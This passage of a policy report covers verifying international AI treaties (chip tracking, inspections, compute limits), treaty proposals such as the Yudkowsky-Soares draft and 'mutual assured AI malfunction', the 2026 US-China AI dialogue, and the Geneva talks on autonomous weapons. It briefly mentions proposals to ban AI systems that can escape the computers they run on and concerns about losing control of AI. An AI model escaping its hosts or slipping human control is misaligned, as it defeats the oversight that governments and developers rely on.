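| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips, servers and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low; needs an authority that can demand it |
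| Checks on a plant's design | Visits during construction to look for hidden rooms | Useful only alongside other methods |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident cameras and enclosures around chips | Data centres already use cameras; secure enclosures need more work |
| Material accountancy | Adding up the work of all the chips | Needs research on sensors and analysis |

The IAEA's swab samples have no good counterpart, because a training run leaves no dust for a later visitor to collect.

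Krawec's low rating for equipment lists is mainly a political judgement. Data-centre operators know what they own, and cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. An open-source database would be easier to set up but much less useful, because news reports and patents can raise suspicions about a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

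### What exists and what is still research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Those available now include billing records, electricity meters, visits to data centres, and software that recognises AI training from its power use and network traffic. The software was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training.

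The technology to locate chips remotely is nearly ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network would locate chips but would not show what they were computing.

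Three proposed technologies still need research: meters built into chips to count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. By one estimate, developing metering and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough new chips into use would take another four years. A lock that stops a large training run from starting until several governments have signed electronically is still only an idea.

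The measures that a treaty most needs are therefore the least mature. Delay in developing them matters because only a few companies can now make advanced chips, and if more countries learn to make them, governments will find it harder to get the same mechanism into every chip. The paper recommends a modest security standard, similar to that of IAEA seals, under which a country may be able to tamper with a chip but not without leaving a trace.

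### Inspecting private companies

AI inspectors would spend much of their time on private companies' premises, as chemical weapons inspectors have done since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. The convention requires each member government to pass laws that make companies report certain chemicals and admit inspectors.

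Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company's duties depend on how much of a chemical it makes. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A factory must declare its production if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and it becomes subject to routine inspection above 200 tonnes. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to report their computing above one threshold and accept inspections above a higher one.

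The convention also protects trade secrets through "managed access". During an inspection of a suspected site, the country's officials may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and log off computers. They may also restrict a chemical analysis to showing whether a sample contains a banned or controlled substance. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. The neutral data centre would similarly limit what inspectors learn about a model to whether it passed.

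A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notice. Wasil and colleagues explain that the suspected country cannot refuse the inspection. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even over Syria.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, blame this partly on powerful allies protecting the suspected country. Their article came out of an April 2026 research event that used arms control data from Uppsala University. They propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger a visit, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but governments would still have to agree on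 how unusual a reading must be to trigger a visit, and a country could still refuse entry.

The case for a new organisation is based on 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95 percent of the agreements between two countries, while about 47 percent of the agreements among many countries used an institution's inspectors. If the first AI treaty were between the United States and China alone, the same figures would support mutual inspection.

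They also argue that inspecting AI would differ in practice from inspecting chemicals. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while leading AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It is less convincing to contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, because the convention also covers chemicals such as phosgene that ordinary factories need.

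### How much could a small site do?

Any treaty of this kind has to let small groups of chips go uninspected. Suppose that sites with up to 16 chips need not register, that the treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site that tried to reach the limit would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. That looks safe, since the model would probably be out of date before its owner finished it. But the answer depends on the technology staying the same.

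| Situation | Time to train an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| 16 chips at one site | 5 years |
| Chips four times as fast | 15 months |
| Algorithms that need a quarter of the operations | 15 months |
| Both improvements | Under 4 months |
| 100 sites with the original chips and algorithms, losing half their speed to slow connections | 36 days |
| 100 such sites with both improvements | Just over 2 days |

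With better algorithms, the model would need only 2.5 × 10²³ operations, so the developer would not break the rule. The treaty would therefore have to lower both its limit on operations and the number of unregistered chips allowed at each site. With both improvements, training would again take about five years only at a site with a single chip, so every chip would have to be registered.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the risk of developers spreading work over many sites is real enough that inspectors should count all the chips one organisation controls, wherever they are.

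Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest letting experts revise the limit regularly. The experts would lower it when a new model matches an older one on a broad set of tests with less computing. The European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, already lets officials change that figure without a new law. Some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶, because the law aims at the leading models, which keep getting larger. A treaty meant to keep a particular ability from spreading would instead have to lower its limit as models come to need less computing to reach that ability.

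No treaty could keep lowering its limit forever, so Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If that work took longer than expected, governments could also slow chip production, at considerable expense.

### Copied weights, chips already sold and secrecy

Inspectors who account for every large group of chips can show that nobody has trained a large new model, but they can do little about copies of an existing one, because a copy needs only a handful of chips to run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves detecting unauthorised use to later research.

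Supporters of verification can reply that using a model on a mass scale still takes many chips. Future chips might also keep weights encrypted so that only approved chips could run them. This might protect a new model from the day its developer finishes it, but not weights that someone has already copied. So a treaty against a dangerous kind of model would have to be working before anyone trained one.

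Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destruction, but companies have already sold millions without such records, which leaves another gap. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting sensors to chips already in use and tracing their owners afterwards. This would work where owners cooperate but would probably miss many smuggled chips. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover gaming chips too.

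Old chips wear out and become outdated, and a large hidden data centre would need electricity, builders and staff, any of which might reveal it, so someone would probably find a site with 100,000 chips eventually. These reasons apply less to chips hidden in many small groups, and Iraq and Libya both hid nuclear programmes from inspectors.

Secrecy may be the hardest political problem. Data centres hold companies' most valuable files and may also do military or intelligence work, so governments could decide that inspection is more dangerous than having no agreement. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make checks credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. If the tools worked, they would ease the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

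The monitoring devices might contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, public designs, to scan the devices, and to take some apart at random. That would take time but seems feasible for a sensor or a network tap, which is far simpler than an AI chip.

Governments would also have to disclose where their data centres are. The superpowers' exchange of missile base locations is only a partial precedent, because each could retaliate if the other attacked. A country that couldn't retaliate might fear that a list of its data centres would be used to choose targets, much as Iran fears that inspectors' reports on its uranium will guide another attack. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. Inspectors would then see less of that equipment, but the data centres would be no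 safer from attack.

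## What AI treaties have been proposed, and what have governments agreed?

The United States and China would have to lead any agreement to inspect AI data centres, and they are not negotiating one. The detailed proposals come from researchers, campaigners and company executives, who have mostly adapted nuclear precedents.

### An agency like the IAEA

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. The authority could inspect the project, require audits and restrict how the developer used its models. The next month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour such an agency.

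The IAEA has an easier task in one respect, because it mostly leaves the five nuclear powers alone. An AI agency that exempted the leading countries would miss nearly all the most advanced work, so the United States and China would have to accept more inspection than the IAEA has ever imposed on them. Supporters can answer that the IAEA started small, long before the NPT gave it wider duties. An AI agency could begin by setting standards and testing models that companies submit voluntarily, then carry out inspections once a treaty authorized them.

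In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues instead proposed an agency modeled on aviation regulation. It would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to join, but it would also require members to block trade with any large economy that stayed out.

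### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The draft would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, the draft would also restrict the steps towards it.

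| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The government reports it beforehand, and a new agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council allows an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned, with the same exceptions |
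| Linking chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only at declared sites under constant monitoring |
| Making AI chips | Only in factories that the agency monitors |
| Research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train | The agency decides whether to supervise or ban it |

Companies could keep running existing models while inspectors checked what the chips were doing. The limit on training new models is low. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computing as the limit would allow. The draft calls its numbers guesses that need further study.

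The rules are much tighter on new models than on altered ones. The 16 unregistered chips in the earlier example would take about five years to reach the limit for a new model, but six months to reach the limit for retraining an old one. Within 18 days they would pass the reporting threshold, but no inspector would be monitoring them.

The restrictions on research, which are meant to stop better algorithms from making the limits obsolete, are the most intrusive part of the draft. The agency could interview former AI researchers, place auditors in companies, and track where the researchers live and work. An American law of 1946 offers a partial precedent, because it treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. But the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against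 *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. AI research is also a much larger field, with many thousands of people working openly in many countries.

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, which a majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors. Challenge inspections are easier to get under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop them. Even under that easier rule, none took place in 25 years, so the draft's rule looks too strict.

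The draft has stricter withdrawal rules than the NPT. A departing member would have to give a year's notice instead of three months, and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment before it left. If the departing government complied, this would prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit.

If sanctions and other pressure failed, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI equipment to stop work towards superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. The member would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the council would review it afterwards.

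The case for a halt depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar halt, possibly for decades, and notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. A risk that high would justify very expensive precautions, but the figure summarises opinions, and experts disagree widely. It is unlikely to persuade a government that thinks the technology is mostly safe.

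### Prohibition and a shared laboratory

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three co-authors, calls for a 20-year ban while countries build institutions that could control the technology. An earlier paper by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposes giving one international laboratory the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. This plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, though the Authority would also have owned the raw material.

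A simple ban would be easy to understand and would treat every country alike, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but it would be hard to decide what the ban covers. Inspectors can recognise a stock of anthrax, but nobody has a test that can tell whether a system will be superintelligent before it is built. *A Narrow Path* therefore also proposes banning more specific things, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape from the computers they run on. These are easier to define, but using AI to improve other AI systems is already a normal part of AI development, so banning it would disrupt the industry immediately.

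### Sharing the benefits

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) is modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep other countries from undercutting the rules, mainly by controlling chip exports.

Atoms for Peace spread useful technology but also helped some countries towards a bomb. O'Keefe's version could avoid part of this problem if members shared AI as an online service, because a supplier can cut off a service at any time but cannot take back a reactor it has built. A government that runs its hospitals on a foreign AI service would therefore want guarantees against being cut off. The larger problem is that a club of American allies can use chips as an incentive only as long as China does not offer something nearly as good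 on easier terms.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals may restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, others would sabotage its project, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each government would hold back. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading powers.

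Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is usually unmistakable. This version requires a government to attack first, based on its guess about how far a rival's research has progressed. AI improves gradually, and a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. A government could strike too early and start a war, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. The bombing of Iran's nuclear plants also shows that an attack can leave the attackers knowing less about what survives. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage and keep data centres away from cities. These measures would make a mistake less likely, but the first already requires a good deal of cooperation.

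### Who would give up what?

The draft treaty gives the clearest terms to examine.

| Party | What it would give up | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead in new models, and much of its companies' expected growth | Inspected limits on China |
| China | Its chance of catching up, and secrecy about its data centres | Inspected limits on a rival that is now slightly ahead |
| Makers of chips and chip-making machines | Freedom to choose customers and improve AI chips | A protected market among members |
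| Other members | The option of building advanced AI, and some privacy | Chips, supervised AI, and a vote in the agency |
| Countries that stay out | Supplies of AI chips, and safety from sabotage | Freedom to do as they like with the chips they already have |

The NPT promised members without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology, which most of them did not have. The draft treaty would mostly let countries that make no chips keep access to chips they can already buy, and they would lose that access by staying out. That could secure signatures, but it is closer to a threat than a reward, and it would probably cause the same resentment that has weakened the NPT. *Chips for Peace* would give these countries a stronger incentive to join, but only if the chip producers kept their promise to share. After the experience with Article VI of the NPT, countries without chip industries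 would want that promise to include dates and amounts.

Taiwan would need special arrangements. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims the island and most governments don't recognise it as a country. The IAEA has solved a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member.

### A violator on the Security Council

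Any serious AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China, and either can veto action against itself in the UN Security Council. The draft gives all five permanent members seats on the new agency's council but only one vote each, so the other members could find any of them in violation. Baruch sought the same result in 1946 when he tried to remove the veto.

Members would still have to enforce a vote to stop a data centre. They could impose sanctions, which would be expensive against either country, or use force, which could start a war between nuclear powers. In practice they would probably use force only against weaker countries. The legality of using force would also be uncertain, since a treaty cannot remove the legal protections of a country that has not signed it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously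 condemned the attack.

The best answer is that great powers have enforced agreements on each other without a higher authority. Under the arms treaties, each side could rebuild its forces if the other cheated, and this worked because a few extra missiles did not decide anything. It would work less well if a short lead in AI could be decisive. Suppose that the gain from cheating in the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model were 200 instead of 100, with the same one-in-ten chance of success and cost of 1. The expected profit would be

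0.1 × 200 − 1 = 19.

That is more than the reward of 15 the cheater could lose, so cheating would be worthwhile even if inspectors were certain to catch it. To deter cheating, other countries would have to offer a much larger reward or be able to stop the programme before it succeeded.

However, a government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, would expect to lose by cheating and would keep to the treaty for its own safety. A treaty to halt superintelligence is therefore easiest to enforce among governments that share the belief behind it, and hardest among those that expect to benefit from building superintelligence.

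### Would a pause reward cheats and concentrate power?

Opponents of a pause expect honest countries to stop while dishonest ones continue in secret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark but argues that the administration should still discuss the pace of development with China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that month for the industry to slow down for safety but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

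This is a strong objection to a pause by one country, or to a mutual pause that nobody can check. It is much weaker against an agreement with working inspections, because each side would stop only while it could see that the other had stopped. The best practical argument against an immediate treaty is that the tools for those inspections may still be years away. But an unlimited race also involves cheating and secret projects, with no inspections to detect them.

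A pause could also concentrate power. Companies that already have the best models would face no new competitors, and an agency that can approve research, chip sales and training runs would have great influence over the economy. Under the draft, the agency's head could change some limits immediately, without a vote, for 30 days. The council would then have to approve the change, and its ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. Supporters of a halt argue that the race could concentrate power far more, since a company or government that controlled superintelligence could act without anyone's approval. That is a good reason to want some limit, but this agency might still have too few checks on its own power.

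### Does agreement require shared fear?

Many supporters of AI diplomacy hope that a common danger will bring rivals together. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a visit to China in April 2026, where they argued that neither country alone can manage the risk of losing control of AI. They report finding a basis for structured talks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern, including Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control. None of these statements commits China to stopping anything, and MIRI had reason to look for encouraging ones because it campaigns for a halt.

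Smallpox eradication shows that rivals can cooperate without fearing the same catastrophe, since each superpower had its own reasons to take part. But neither had to give up anything it valued. The NPT and the arms treaties did require sacrifices. Fear of nuclear war helped governments accept those sacrifices, although that fear had not been enough to produce an agreement in 1946.

Smallpox is therefore a good precedent for small projects that serve both sides, such as exchanging test methods or warning each other about criminals who misuse AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends this kind of technical exchange and advises against an arms control negotiation. It proposes leaving export controls and open models off the agenda, and sending technical experts along with senior officials, because the previous official meeting,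 in Geneva in 2024, stalled. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. A limit on training would demand much more of both sides, and the smallpox campaign gives little reason to expect one without shared fear.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

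Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. At talks in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

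The presidents approved both ideas in Washington that week. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. It did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry's own list of results confirms the dialogue and the channel. The two accounts differ on the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", while the ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

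The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which was useful because both leaders were prepared to use it. In February 2023 Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. An AI incident might leave only minutes to respond.

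On 10 November Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),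 Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the principle that Xi and President Biden endorsed in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also leaves more room for disagreement. For example, a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but probably not in the way most people would want. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

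Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". China publicly supports human control and a central role for the UN, a position its foreign ministry repeated on 28 September (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), but it opposes safety measures that would hold back its own companies.

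Even a government that wanted a treaty might struggle to negotiate one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither China nor the United States yet has a body with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. China's foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for it.

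### The experts' proposal of September

In September, newspapers reported that American and Chinese experts had proposed "nuclear-style safeguards" for AI. The source is *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), in which Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each give their country's perspective. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that had met 14 times since 2019, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026).

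*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes separate recommendations by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two governments to have a military hotline for AI incidents and agree on a definition of "meaningful human control".

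These rules are meant to prevent an accidental war, so their precedent is the hotline rather than the NPT. The report mentions no inspection agency or limit on computing power. Neither government has endorsed the recommendations, but Jiang's definition would address the main weakness of the understanding reached in Shenzhen two months later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, also describes the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as a promising area for agreement. It casts doubt on whether governments can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three major nuclear powers.

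Rules of this kind are hard to verify, because a satellite can count silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program gave an order. Each side would mostly have to trust the other to comply, though both have a strong interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war.

### The White House accord and the UN panel

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Outside auditors could find problems that a company would prefer to hide, a check that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. But the accord places no duties on Chinese developers.

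The UN's main contribution so far is scientific advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI every year, and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it. The panel is not supposed to tell governments what to do in its reports, and military AI is outside its remit. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

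The United States also lost the 1966 vote on the smallpox budget, but it kept funding a campaign it wanted to succeed. A UN panel can study AI without American support, but a UN agency would need American consent to inspect American data centres.

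## Which precedent fits humanlike robots?

Inspecting data centres would do little about most of the dangers people associate with humanlike robots. The main concerns are robots that choose and attack human targets, machines that pass for people, companions that make their users dependent, and machines that might be conscious. None of these requires a human-shaped body. A small drone can hunt people, a voice on the telephone can pass for a person, and a chatbot can become someone's closest companion.

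| Concern | What a rule would restrict | Could outsiders see a breach? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking people | A use: letting a machine choose human targets | Rarely, because the choice happens in software | The bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers |
| Passing for a person | A behaviour: hiding that it is a machine | Fairly easily in a public service, much less so in a fraud | Laws against counterfeit money |
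| Fostering dependence | A way of designing products | Partly, from company records | Tobacco control |
| Possible consciousness | A kind of research | No reliable test exists | Limits on embryo research |

A ban on human-shaped robots would be the easiest rule to check, because anyone can see whether a robot has a head and two arms. But it would not cover drones, voice assistants or chatbots, and it would forbid harmless warehouse robots whose makers chose the shape because stairs, shelves and tools are built for people.

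### Why nuclear controls fit poorly

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, but robots have no such scarce ingredient. They need motors, gears, batteries, cameras and software, and manufacturers use similar parts in cars, electric bicycles and phones. If a factory makes a million small motors a year and one in a thousand goes missing, the missing motors would be enough for 33 robots with 30 motors each, but inspectors couldn't tell from the shortfall whether the motors had gone into robots or washing machines.

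Strong magnets made with rare-earth metals are a possible bottleneck because China produces most of them, but carmakers also ran short when China restricted exports in 2025. Controls on AI chips would not help much either, since they target data centres and a small weapon can run on a much less powerful processor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for such ordinary goods. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* explains that the convention bans toxic chemicals only as weapons and permits peaceful chemistry. A robot treaty could likewise ban a purpose without restricting the parts, but inspectors would then have much less to count.

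### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers. A weapon is autonomous because of how it works, regardless of its appearance, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). After someone activates it, the weapon attacks targets that its sensors match to a stored description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

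The convention's members agreed in 2013 to study the subject, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed, but in December 2021 the members could not agree to start treaty negotiations, a failure that Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blamed on the major military powers. Two years later the members asked the group to write "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

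Even the definition was hard to settle. A 2025 draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy that September over the word "identify". By December, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target.

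The extra word narrows the definition if a weapon has to perform all three tasks. A government could claim that a device that fires at any source of heat does not identify anything, or that a soldier had already identified the target by entering its description. The December draft rules out the second claim, because a weapon still meets the definition if a person set the target's parameters.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report defines the weapons and affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version leaves out ethics, weapon design and development, predictability and traceability. Traceability would have been especially useful because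 records of how a weapon chose its target could help investigators find out whether anyone had been in control.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the members begin negotiations at their review conference that November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

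About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The American government had announced a principle of human involvement in Shenzhen two days earlier, but it was evidently less willing to accept a binding one.

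The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before to call for negotiations. That vote shows wide support but cannot bind the countries that build the weapons.

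### The arguments over a weapons treaty

Opponents say that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new limits and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. India warned against stigmatising new technology. American and British diplomats have argued that automatic systems can identify targets faster and more accurately than soldiers, and so protect civilians.

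Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, thinks the most serious argument for them may be that they would kill fewer civilians. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he replies that this argument depends on the assumption that armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If each attack killed half as many civilians but cheap weapons led to five times as many attacks, civilian deaths would be two and a half times as high.

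Russell is more worried about deliberate mass killing. He describes a flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might eventually hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all. Russell admits that this scenario is speculative, but his reasoning is sound, because an attacker who does not need an operator for each weapon can use far more at once.

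He therefore appeals to the self-interest of powerful states. He thinks the United States gave up biological weapons because they would have become cheap and widespread, which would have made it less secure, and that the same applies to swarms. He has also considered a narrower ban on small anti-personnel weapons, which would let the major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. He thinks this would be better than nothing, but that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit and that the ban would tacitly accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

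The ICRC's objection is mainly legal. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of illegally killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus can stop being a military object, since it may carry troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

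The ICRC's proposed ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase taken from the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. That treaty bans mines that explode when someone steps on them but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban machines that target people, and it wants to add a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which would cover unforeseen inventions. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply, because lawyers can disagree about how much control is meaningful.

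Compliance would still be hard to check in advance. A software update could turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one without changing anything an inspector can see. After an attack, investigators might learn more from wreckage, witnesses and records, but the attacker would control most of the records.

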